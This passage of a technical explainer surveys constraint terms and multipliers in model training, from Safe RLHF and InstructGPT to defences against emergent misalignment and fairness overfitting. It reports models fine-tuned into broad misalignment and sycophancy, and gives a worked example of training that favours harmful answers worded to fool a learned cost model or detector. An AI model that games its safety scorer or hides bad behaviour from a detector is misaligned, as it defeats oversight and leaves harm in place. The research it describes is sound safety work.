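The weight again approaches 2, but from above, and the model stays within the limit throughout. The basic barrier is undefined when C is above ε, so a model that starts outside the limit needs a modified version. Dhillon and colleagues enforce the constraints gradually during fine-tuning, which merges two training stages that developers usually run separately. The experiments they presented limited answer length, which is easy to measure exactly, so their success is only weak evidence that the method would work for harmlessness.

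Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, report that methods such as Safe RLHF can fail to converge. Their alternative, CAID, updates the multiplier λ less often. It trains the language model for a full pass through the data with λ held constant, measures how safe the answers have become, and then changes λ.

For a network that produces one fixed output, even training to completion between multiplier updates might not help. In the cosine example, the multiplier would hover around 1 while the model jumped between the two ends. A language model can avoid this because it produces a probability distribution over answers, so it can mix them to meet a limit on the average.

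If the model could represent any distribution, the best one for a given λ would have a simple formula. The probability of each answer would be proportional to

p₀ exp[(r + λs)/β]

where p₀ is its probability under the reference model, r is its helpfulness score, s is its safety score, and β is the weight on staying close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model chooses equally often between a risky answer with r = 1 and s = 0 and a refusal with r = 0 and s = 1. With β = 1, the refusal's new probability is e^λ/(e^λ + e). To make it 90%, λ must be 1 + log 9, or about 3.2, a value the developer can calculate before any training.

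An earlier method calculates λ this way, then trains the model once. A real network can't match the ideal distribution exactly, so the trained model may miss the target. CAID starts from the calculated λ and corrects it after measuring the result. Zhang and colleagues prove that the remaining error depends on how closely the network can approximate the ideal distribution.

They tested both methods on a model with seven billion parameters, aiming to raise its average safety score by amounts from 3 to 9. For each update of λ, CAID generated 64 answers to each of 600 prompts, or 38,400 answers in total. CAID came closer to all seven targets than the one-off method, which fell short of the low targets and overshot the high ones. CAID also gave more helpful answers at the same level of safety. The two methods trained for the same number of passes through the data, but CAID needed extra computation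 to generate and score answers. The main results used the same scoring models for training and testing, so they don't show whether people would find the answers safer.

A second experiment required improvements in both harmlessness and humour, with 14 combinations of targets. The trained models generally came close to both targets. The table gives some of the changes in helpfulness.

| Harmlessness target | Humour target | Change in helpfulness |
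|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | +0.84 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | +0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

Raising the humour target by 0.9 lowered helpfulness by only 0.15, while raising the harmlessness target by 0.45 lowered it by about 0.4. A developer fixing the weights in advance would have had to guess this difference. Zhang and colleagues say larger models and more complex constraints still need testing.

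## What have weighted terms achieved in language models?

Loss terms with fixed weights have reduced much of the damage that fine-tuning does to language models. In 2022 OpenAI used one to preserve skills that its training for helpfulness had been eroding. More recent experiments have used them to limit the spread of bad behaviour beyond the fine-tuning task, in some cases reducing it by more than 90%. The results depend heavily on which data the added term covers, and the benefit may be lost if the model is later trained without the term.

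### Preserving skills in InstructGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3, an earlier language model, to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the process. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to maximise

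E[r(y)] − β E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))] + γ E[log π(x)]

Here r(y) is the predicted preference for the model's answer y to a customer's prompt, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and x is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The second average is the KL divergence from π₀. If the task loss L is −E[r(y)], the objective adds two constraint terms to it, the KL divergence with weight β and the cross-entropy of the original text with weight γ.

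OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. For each small batch, the training code computed the reinforcement-learning gradient, then the gradient on the original text, multiplied the second by γ and added the two. InstructGPT's main objective represented people's preferences and the added gradient preserved skill, whereas most of the earlier examples added a gradient for a social requirement to a task loss that measured skill.

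Ouyang and colleagues added the γ term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter version when each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Without the γ term | With the γ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
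| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The γ term recovered most of the losses, and people liked the model's answers to customers' prompts about as much as before. But the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular myths, fell from 75% to 69%. For the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, it fell from 52% to 29%. The original training text presumably contains many of the same myths, so the term may have restored some of them along with the lost skills.

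On the smallest model, any γ of 20 or more recovered the scores on SQuAD and DROP, but larger values lowered the predicted preference. A γ of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes, and human ratings hardly depended on its exact value. The ratings were more sensitive to β, and were poor at 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

Raising β couldn't replace the γ term. With γ at zero, even a β of 2, 100 times the usual value, did not restore the test scores, and it sharply lowered the predicted preference. The KL term compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, whereas the γ term covers a broad sample of text. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the original data were critical.

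They also varied the amount of original text without changing γ. With four passages for each answer the model generated, the loss on the original text often rose during training, because fewer passages give a noisier gradient. They settled on eight, which doubled the training time compared with leaving the term out.

Neither term was meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests. The training favoured helpfulness even when a request was harmful. Later methods such as Safe RLHF changed this priority by putting a limit on harm.

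### Bad behaviour that spreads

Fine-tuning can damage a model's conduct as well as its skills, as in emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to write insecure code may, for example, claim that humans should be enslaved. Emergent misalignment differs from the weakened refusals that SafeGrad and SPF address, because the model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions as well as to dangerous requests.

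Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced it, but found it very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

The cause is uncertain too. Kaczér and colleagues attribute one explanation to a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues. According to that explanation, a model's parameters change less when it becomes generally misaligned than when it becomes misaligned in one narrow area. If that is right, ordinary training on bad medical advice tends to find the general solution first. A constraint term could help by giving the general solution a higher loss than the narrow one.

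The experiments below therefore measure how often the model gives bad answers to general questions, which should stay low, and how often it gives bad answers in the area it was trained on, which should stay high because that is the task. Training a model to give bad medical advice makes a demanding test. It stands in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere, such as a modest drive for power in a model that manages workers.

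### A penalty on 300 examples

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medicine. It compared seven defences, most of which used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Mixing these examples into the training data didn't help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving them a larger weight made the model better behaved in general, but it learned less of the task. A KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on the same examples close to the original model's gave a better trade-off. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did about as well.

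The results varied little between runs. Azarbal and colleagues also cite an independent test on the same medical data in which a KL penalty outperformed mixing. Longer training with the penalty improved the trade-off further, but none of the methods removed it.

A second experiment used a Gemma model with two billion parameters, trained on problems about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model became better at mathematics but also sycophantic, confirming users' false claims even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The sycophancy spread to questions about capital cities and medicine.

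To prevent sycophancy, Azarbal and colleagues used examples in which the assistant corrects a user about a capital city. Projecting the task gradient, as in gradient surgery, gave the best combination of mathematical skill and low sycophancy. A KL penalty and a penalty on changes in internal representations also looked promising, but the ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals were wide, even with six training runs per method. Sycophancy also varied widely between runs of ordinary fine-tuning.

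### Several defences on four datasets

Kaczér and colleagues tested a wider range of data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of either insecure code or subtly harmful answers about law, medicine or security. They asked it eight general questions, each in three formats. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

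The table averages their results over the four datasets. Each dataset had a single run per method.

| Defence | Setting | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Distance between activations | λ = 1 | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Random safe examples | 5% extra data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
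| Selected safe examples | 5% extra data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Persona vector | strength 5 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment, but also nearly half of what the model was supposed to learn. Adding safe examples, selected by the ranking described earlier, reduced misalignment slightly more without impairing the model's learning of the task. None of the misaligned models used for the ranking had trained on the dataset being tested, so the method doesn't require knowing in advance what a customer will upload.

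The persona vector, a different kind of defence, adds a pattern associated with evil behaviour to the model's internal activations during training, so that training is less likely to change the parameters to produce that pattern. It worked very well against general misalignment but interfered with the task. When Kaczér and colleagues used it with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy was 66% at a strength of 1 and 38% at a strength of 5, compared with 91% for ordinary training.

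### How a KL penalty can block the task

The results for the KL penalty depend strongly on its weight. On the medical data, the trade-off looked like this:

| Weight λ | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

With a weight of 1, the model hardly learned the task. The best weight also varied between datasets. On insecure code, a weight of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% with almost no effect on the task, but on the medical data the same weight removed only about half of the misalignment.

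Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL divergence on the fine-tuning data itself, so the penalty directly opposes the answers that the task loss trains the model to give. If the original model gives the required next word a probability of 0.001, the combined loss is lowest when the new probability is about 0.97 with a KL weight of 0.1, about 0.49 with a weight of 0.3, and about 0.18 with a weight of 1. The less probable an answer was under the original model, the harder it is for the new model to learn.

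To test whether this matters for harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues made up an arithmetic exercise in which the symbols can change meaning. The easiest version keeps the usual meanings, another swaps the meanings of + and ×, and the rest shuffle more of the symbols. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Training | Usual meanings | First swap | Second swap | Third swap |
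|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| No defence | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Selected safe examples | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned none of the new meanings, a larger effect than the calculation above suggests for a weight of 0.1. The model made only one pass through the data, and even without a defence it solved barely a third of the problems, so the pull towards the right answers may have been too weak to overcome the penalty.

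On more realistic tasks, the penalty did less harm. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model reached 91% without a penalty, 88% with a weight of 0.1, 78% with 0.3 and 61% with 1, which is below the 66% it scored before training. Kaczér and colleagues do not determine how often a KL penalty would interfere with real customers' tasks.

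### The share of safe data as a weight

When safe examples are part of the training data, the ratio of safe examples to task examples acts as the weight. Adding 5% more data corresponds to λ = 0.05, and adding 50% more corresponds to λ = 0.5. The averages below, over the same four datasets, show the results as Kaczér and colleagues added more safe examples.

| Extra data | Weight λ | Misaligned, random examples | Misaligned, selected examples | Incoherent, random examples | Incoherent, selected examples |
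|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 10.1% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 11.9% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 29.6% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 26.4% | 13.4% |

Misalignment fell steadily as the share rose, as expected when a weight increases. Task performance hardly changed, which suggests that this constraint conflicts with the task much less than a KL penalty on the task data does. But when the examples were random, adding more made the model much more likely to give incoherent answers. Selecting the examples avoided this side effect.

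The right share of extra data depends on the model. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers to 30.3% of general questions. Adding selected examples reduced this to 4.5% with 5% extra data and 0.3% with 50%. The KL penalty with λ = 0.1 reduced it to 2.8%, so on this larger model it prevented more misaligned answers than the 5% mixture, but it again greatly reduced performance on the task.

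If training averages the loss over words, longer answers count for more, so the number of examples is an imprecise measure of the weight. If the safe answers were eight times as long as the task answers, 5% extra examples would have a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.05. Differences in length can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they accounted for most of an initial finding that a few aligned examples could reverse misalignment almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A test of mixed-in data should therefore match the lengths of the safe and harmful answers.

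### Why mixing worked in one study and failed in the other

Azarbal and colleagues mixed in about 300 safe examples and saw no benefit. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in about 270 and removed most of the misalignment, even when they chose the examples at random. On the medical data, the closest comparison, random examples cut misalignment from 19.8% to 4.4%. The number of examples therefore can't explain the difference between the two results.

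The quality of the examples probably explains part of the difference. Azarbal and colleagues took theirs from a dataset in which people picked the better of two answers, and some of the preferred answers weren't very good in themselves. When they mixed in a more diverse safety dataset, general alignment improved. The random examples in the other study came from a large collection of ordinary requests with helpful answers on many subjects.

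The source of the answers also affects how mixing compares with a KL penalty. If the original model wrote the safe answers, the average cross-entropy for one next word is

−Σ p₀(v) log p(v) = Σ p₀(v) log[p₀(v)/p(v)] − Σ p₀(v) log p₀(v)

where p₀ is the original model's prediction and p is the new model's. The last sum doesn't depend on the new model, so it has no gradient. The sum before it is a KL divergence, with the two models in the opposite order from the version used earlier. Mixing in the original model's own answers is therefore a noisy way of applying a KL penalty on those prompts.

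The two terms have different effects when the answers come from a source other than the original model. Suppose the original model begins an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time, and the only safe example begins with "Certainly". Cross-entropy raises the probability of "Certainly" towards 100%, whereas the KL penalty keeps it near 40%. Azarbal and colleagues suggested that this difference probably explains their result, because mixing taught the model the patterns of that particular dataset while the penalty kept it close to the original model's broader behaviour.

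They suggested repeating the test with answers from the original model. Kaczér and colleagues ran something similar on their own data. Adding 5% extra data left 2.4% of general answers misaligned when the data came from the original model, and 2.2% when it was random examples from the collection. Incoherent answers were less common with the original model's data, at 12.9% instead of 18.5%, and at 1.8% instead of 7.4% on the larger model. So the source of the added answers mattered more for coherence than for alignment, and the poor quality of the preference data may better explain why mixing failed.

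The two KL penalties also covered different data. Azarbal and colleagues computed theirs on the 300 safe examples, as SafeGrad does with its safety examples. This lets the model change its answers about medicine as long as its answers to the safe prompts stay the same. Kaczér and colleagues needed no safe examples, but their penalty penalized every change that the task required. Neither group compared the two placements on the same model and data, which would be the most direct way to measure how much placement matters.

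Finally, the percentages from the two studies can't be compared directly because the groups counted misalignment differently. Azarbal and colleagues counted every answer scoring below 80 as misaligned, because the original model never scored lower than that. An incoherent or mildly bad answer could therefore count as misaligned in their study but not under the threshold of 30. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the rate of emergent misalignment measured from the same answers. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of their scoring with a stronger judge, the percentages changed but the ranking of the methods didn't.

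### Penalising internal features

Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty on the distance between activations at weights from 0.01 to 1, and neither misalignment nor task performance changed much at any of them. This suggests the weights were too small to influence training, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used far larger weights on a more selective penalty. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice until it became generally misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, to find features that had changed from the original model. They kept the few that could cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in the misaligned one.

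They then repeated the fine-tuning with the constraint term

C = average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is a feature's activation in the new model and z₀ is its activation in the original. For features that fall as misalignment rises, the sign of the difference is reversed. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning moves one of the chosen features in the bad direction, so the model can change freely in other ways.

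With λ = 13,000, general misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and task performance fell by 4.1%. The features found with financial advice also worked for the other subjects. The two studies' weights are in different units, but a weight this large shows that a maximum of 1 may be a poor guide for penalties on activations.

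### Longer training and training without the penalty

BLOCK-EM's protection weakened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for much longer. Misalignment returned even though the penalty was still in the loss, and their tests suggest that the model was now producing the misalignment through other features or layers.

Stopping training earlier may be a simple alternative to any penalty. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models at regular intervals as they learned to write insecure code. In the seven runs that led to emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill before the misalignment appeared (range 75% to 100%). A developer would have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and might lose the last part of the skill. But a penalty that reduces task performance as much as the KL penalty did on the medical data would do worse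 than stopping at the average point in these runs.

Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that a small amount of further training without the penalty brought it back. The one-parameter example behaves similarly. With L = (θ − 3)², C = θ² and λ = 1, training settles at θ = 1.5, where C is 2.25. If the developer then continues training without the constraint gradient at a learning rate of 0.1, three steps raise θ to about 2.23 and C to almost 5.

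In a large model, this outcome is less certain. If the narrowly misaligned solution were as good for the task as the general one, the task gradient there would be close to zero and further training would change the model little. The quick return of misalignment suggests that the narrow solution is unstable without the penalty, which fits the explanation that general misalignment is easier to learn. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can include the penalty in every run, but can't enforce this once others have the parameters and can train the model themselves.

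## Does a low constraint term mean that the requirement is met?

A constraint term can be low while the requirement behind it fails. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their model for much longer, misalignment returned even though the loss still included a penalty on the model's internal features. Training may have measured the term only on examples the model had already seen, the term may be a poor substitute for the requirement, or no one may have specified how low it had to be. Increasing the term's weight doesn't reliably fix any of these problems and can make a poor substitute more harmful.

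### People the model has not seen

Suppose a lender has training data on 100 applicants from each of two groups, and its model approves 60 in group A and 50 in group B. A simple model can close this gap only by changing its general rule, for example by giving less weight to years at the current address, and the new rule also applies to future applicants. A flexible model can close the gap on the training data by identifying ten approved applicants in group A from quirks in their data, such as an unusual combination of income and postcode, and refusing only them. Few future applicants will share those quirks, so the lender will still approve about 60% of group A and 50% of group B.

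A penalty on the difference in errors between two groups has almost nothing to reduce if the network memorises the right answer for every training example, because it then makes no training errors in either group. The network may still make many more mistakes with one group than with the other on new data.

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues looked for this problem in a network that recognises five conditions in chest X-rays. They added penalties meant to make it work equally well for men and women. The table gives the average difference in the area under the ROC curve between men and women.

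| Penalty | Training images | Held-out images | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Difference in error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Ratio of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The gap on the training images was tiny even without a penalty. On the roughly 45,000 held-out images, the gaps hardly differed with and without penalties, so the safer conclusion is that the penalties had little effect on fairness on new data. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data than no penalty, but they base this on a test set of 234 images, of which only about 105 show women.

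In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on the COMPAS data on reoffending, with 1,050 training runs for each result. Every method, including ordinary training, was less fair on new data than on its training data, especially when it had few examples. With some fairness terms, this drop in fairness was twice as large as with ordinary training. The table shows the gap in average predictions between men and women on new data.

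| Fairness term | 250 examples | 2,500 examples | 2,500 examples, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean predictions | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Ten times as much data halved the gap for the difference in means but barely changed it for the other two terms. Overfitting should shrink as the data grows, so most of their remaining gap probably has another cause, such as a weight that was too low.

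Laakom and colleagues also prove a limit on how much fairness can worsen on new data. It depends on how much the trained model reveals about its training examples, and on the sizes of the two groups through the factor

1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

For 1,000 people, this factor is about 0.004 if the groups are equal in size and 0.020 if one group has only 50 members, which makes the limit five times looser. They therefore tried batches drawn half from each group, which cut the gap about tenfold for two of the terms. But balanced batches show the model the same members of the smaller group more often, without adding new ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from steadier estimates of the constraint term during training.

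### Separate data for the weight

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) reduce overfitting to the constraint by splitting the training data in half. They train the model's parameters on one half and adjust the multipliers according to the model's actual violations on the other.

A network with thousands of parameters can memorise its half of the data. Each constraint's multiplier is a single number, so it can strengthen or weaken the penalty but can't single out individual people. For one version of the method, Cotter and colleagues prove a limit, independent of model size, on how much violations can differ between the multipliers' half and new data. With one constraint on a rate, 1,000 people in that half, losses between 0 and 1, and an optimisation tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about seven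 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is too loose to certify most fairness requirements, but the method may do much better than its guarantee.

They tested a simpler version, without the guarantee, on four datasets. Each dataset had several constraints. The table gives the largest violation on new data, averaged over 100 runs. "Shared" means that the parameters and multipliers both used all the training data.

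| Task | Violation, no constraint | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 0.300 | 0.001 | none | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| Matching business records | 0.278 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| High income (Adult) | 0.075 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 34.9% | 37.8% |

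With shared data, the COMPAS model met its constraints in training by a margin of 0.005 but violated them by 0.029 on new data. Using separate data removed most of that violation but raised the error rate by about three percentage points, probably because only half as many examples were available to fit the parameters. In a simulated test with networks of 5, 10 and 100 hidden units, separate data helped the largest network most, as expected if the problem is memorisation.

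Splitting the data made no difference to violations in the business records task. That task had 19 constraints, 16 of them about individual countries, so the half of the data used for the multipliers may have contained too few examples from some countries to measure a violation reliably.

Cherepanova and colleagues also used held-out data, but without success. With the penalty on error rates, the average gap on the test set was 0.091, compared with 0.087 when they computed the penalty on the training images. The important difference from Cotter and colleagues' method may be that they trained the network to lower the penalty on the held-out images, so its parameters could overfit to those images too. Cotter and colleagues never use gradients from the held-out half to update the parameters.

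Data used to set a weight can't also provide an independent check of the result. In Troxell and colleagues' experiments, weights that passed on validation data sometimes failed badly on new data. Checking the final model requires a third set of examples that had no influence on the parameters, the weights or the choice between models.

### What a guarantee for new data requires

Classical learning theory can bound how much the total loss L + λC changes on new data, but this bounds C only loosely. With λ = 0.1, a rise of 0.01 in the total could mean that C has risen by 0.1, or by more if the task loss has fallen. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, add that such a bound doesn't show whether the model met the requirement in the first place.

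They therefore define success by two conditions, which must hold together with high probability. The task loss must be within a small tolerance of the best that any feasible model can achieve, and each constraint must hold to within the same tolerance. If training finds the best model that meets the constraints on the sample, the number of examples needed is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ))/τ²

where τ is the tolerance, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and d measures how flexible the class of models is. Halving the tolerance takes four times as much data. Learning without constraints follows the same formula, so on this measure constraints don't make learning harder. But d is usually enormous for a large neural network, and the formula then asks for more examples than anyone has.

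Finding the best feasible network is also difficult, so Chamon and Ribeiro prove a similar result for training with multipliers. Its assumptions include that the losses are convex in the model's predictions, that the network can closely approximate a convex class of functions, and that some network meets the constraints with some margin. Training must also nearly minimise the weighted loss each time the multipliers change. Under these conditions, the network's limited flexibility can raise the task loss but doesn't add to the violation. In their experiments, they updated the multipliers after each pass through the data instead of training to completion, and they acknowledge that the convergence guarantee no longer holds.

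In their fairness test, a small network that predicted income changed its answer for about 8% of people in the test set when the researchers reversed the recorded gender. With a constraint on each training example, it changed its answer for under 1%. However, this requirement is easy to carry over to new people because a model could meet it by ignoring the gender column. That wouldn't remove the influence of other features that correlate with gender. The 2026 paper *Everywhere Learning* uses the same kind of guarantee for requirements that must hold at individual points as well as on average.

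These guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. That assumption fails when a lender expands to another region, or when a chatbot's users find new ways to ask for dangerous help.

### Errors in a learned cost

More data can't correct a constraint term that measures the wrong thing. This matters most when the term comes from a learned cost model, because training can favor answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. If it underestimates an answer's harm by 0.9 and the constraint has weight λ, the penalty is too small by 0.9λ. Doubling the weight doubles the advantage the answer gets from this error.

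For example, suppose a language model can answer a dangerous request in three ways, and training maximises helpfulness minus λ times predicted harm.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Actual harm | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, in unusual wording | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 changes the best-scoring answer from the openly harmful one to the unusually worded one, which reduces predicted harm by 90% but leaves actual harm unchanged. The safe answer scores best only when the weight is above 40. If the cost model's errors were slightly worse, with a prediction of 0 for the unusual wording and 0.05 for the safe answer, the safe answer would never score best, and raising the weight would increase the unusually worded answer's lead over it.

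A multiplier helps only if it responds to something more accurate than the cost model. With the predictions in the table and a limit of 0.2, a multiplier based on predicted harm would stop rising once the model switched to the unusual wording. A multiplier based on human judgements of actual harm would keep rising until the model switched to the safe answer. With the worse predictions, this second multiplier would rise forever, which would at least show the developer that something was wrong. The same concern applies to penalties based on a detector of bad behaviour, since a model can lower the penalty by making its bad behaviour harder to detect.

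Real training may never produce the unusual wording, so the risk depends on the weight and on how widely and how long training searches. A developer can also check for the problem directly by having people or an independent model judge the final answers.

### The wrong measurement or the wrong groups

A constraint term can also measure a part of the system that is discarded before use. Cherepanova and colleagues trained face-recognition networks with a penalty on the difference in loss between men and women. During training, a final layer sorts photographs by identity, and the penalty applies to that layer's output. In use, the system discards this layer and compares the internal representations of two photographs instead. The penalty made the training results fairer but greatly reduced accuracy, and the gap between men and women stayed close to its original size on new people. Overfitting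 could explain this, or the network may have become fairer mainly in the discarded layer.

Even an accurate constraint term applies only to the groups it includes. Of the three penalties in the X-ray experiment, only the one on the difference in losses reduced the gap between men and women on the small test set, but it also increased the disparity between age groups. If the developer wanted a network that works well for everyone, the lower constraint term was misleading.

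### One trigger and its category

Azarbal and colleagues measured how little protection a narrow set of examples may give. They trained a small Gemma model to name a colour when given a point and a word, called a trigger. The triggers came from seven categories, including foods, animals, positive emotions and random strings of characters. After training, the model answered every test correctly, including those with new points and new triggers.

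They then fine-tuned the model on nine words for positive emotions, each with 20 points, and changed the correct colours for that category only. The model learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. To protect the old behaviour, they added 20 points for one trigger from another category and repeated the fine-tuning. If training samples every example equally often, the added points act as a constraint term with a weight of 20/180, or about 0.11.

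The model learned the right colours for the added trigger but generally not for other triggers in the same category, let alone those in other categories. The exception was random strings, where adding a single trigger restored much of the accuracy on unseen strings. A larger weight would probably not have helped the model generalise, because it was already answering the added examples correctly, so their gradient would have been close to zero.

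Adding five triggers from one category worked better. It raised accuracy within that category and, for some categories, in others as well. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect, perhaps because they are close in meaning to the category the fine-tuning changed.

Azarbal and colleagues don't claim that this exercise captures the full complexity of alignment. It also tests a term that covers too few cases, not a model that exploits errors in a learned cost. But they saw a similar pattern in their sycophancy experiment. Only examples about greatest common divisors, not those from more distant subjects, stopped the model from agreeing with false claims about greatest common divisors. So a low loss on a few hundred safe answers may be weak evidence that the model will respond safely to requests on other subjects.

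### Stating a level

Even if the constraint term measures the right thing on new data, whether a value of 0.04 is low enough depends on what the developer promised. A fixed weight does not guarantee any particular level. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate their concern about accountability with a classifier that is supposed to have no gap between groups. Its developer accepts a small gap in exchange for accuracy, then reports only the accuracy.

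In the one-parameter example, with L = (θ − 3)² and C = θ², lowering the weight from 2 to 1.5 raises C from 1 to 1.44. C can also change while the weight stays the same. If the developer doubles the task loss, perhaps by changing how the code averages it, a weight of 2 gives C = 2.25 instead of 1.

A stated level, such as a gap of at most five percentage points, is a claim that other people can test and dispute. With a fixed weight, they can still measure the gap but have no stated level to compare it with.

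Ramirez and colleagues accept that many social aims have no natural threshold. Developers of a hiring model in the United States can use the 80% rule, but there is no comparable rule for how polite a chatbot has to be. An invented threshold can look more objective than it is and may discourage improvement beyond it. Chamon and Ribeiro add that the policies that set requirements can themselves be a source of bias, so meeting a requirement doesn't make a model fair.

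A stated limit can fail on new data as badly as a penalty. The COMPAS model with shared data met its stated limits in training but violated them on new people. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this problem and answer that penalties generalise no better. That is a fair answer, but it means that training a model to meet a limit shouldn't count as evidence that the deployed model meets it.

### What a developer would have to report

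To check a claim that a model meets a required level, a reader needs to know the level, when and why it was chosen, and exactly what it limits, such as the difference between groups in average scores or approval rates. The reader also needs results on data that was not used to train the model, set the constraint's weight or select the model, along with the number of people in each group.

Checking whether the requirement is met can take more people than developers expect. Suppose two groups' approval rates may differ by at most five percentage points, and the measured gap is two. With 500 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about six points, so the real gap could exceed the limit. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 2,100 people per group.

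Suppose a requirement allows a chatbot to give a harmful answer to at most one request in a thousand. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets it, a developer would need to test about 3,000 independent requests and find no harmful answers. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the developer would need about 3,750. The result applies only to requests like those in the test, so the developer would also have to describe how they chose the requests and who or what judged the answers.

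If the developer treats the constraint as a preference, there is no required level to check. The useful evidence is task performance and the constraint value, both measured on new data, at the chosen weight and at several higher and lower weights. A reader could then see, for example, that halving the constraint value would have lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, and could dispute the developer's choice. If the developer publishes the same measurements for each new version, an unannounced reduction in the weight should show up as a higher constraint value.
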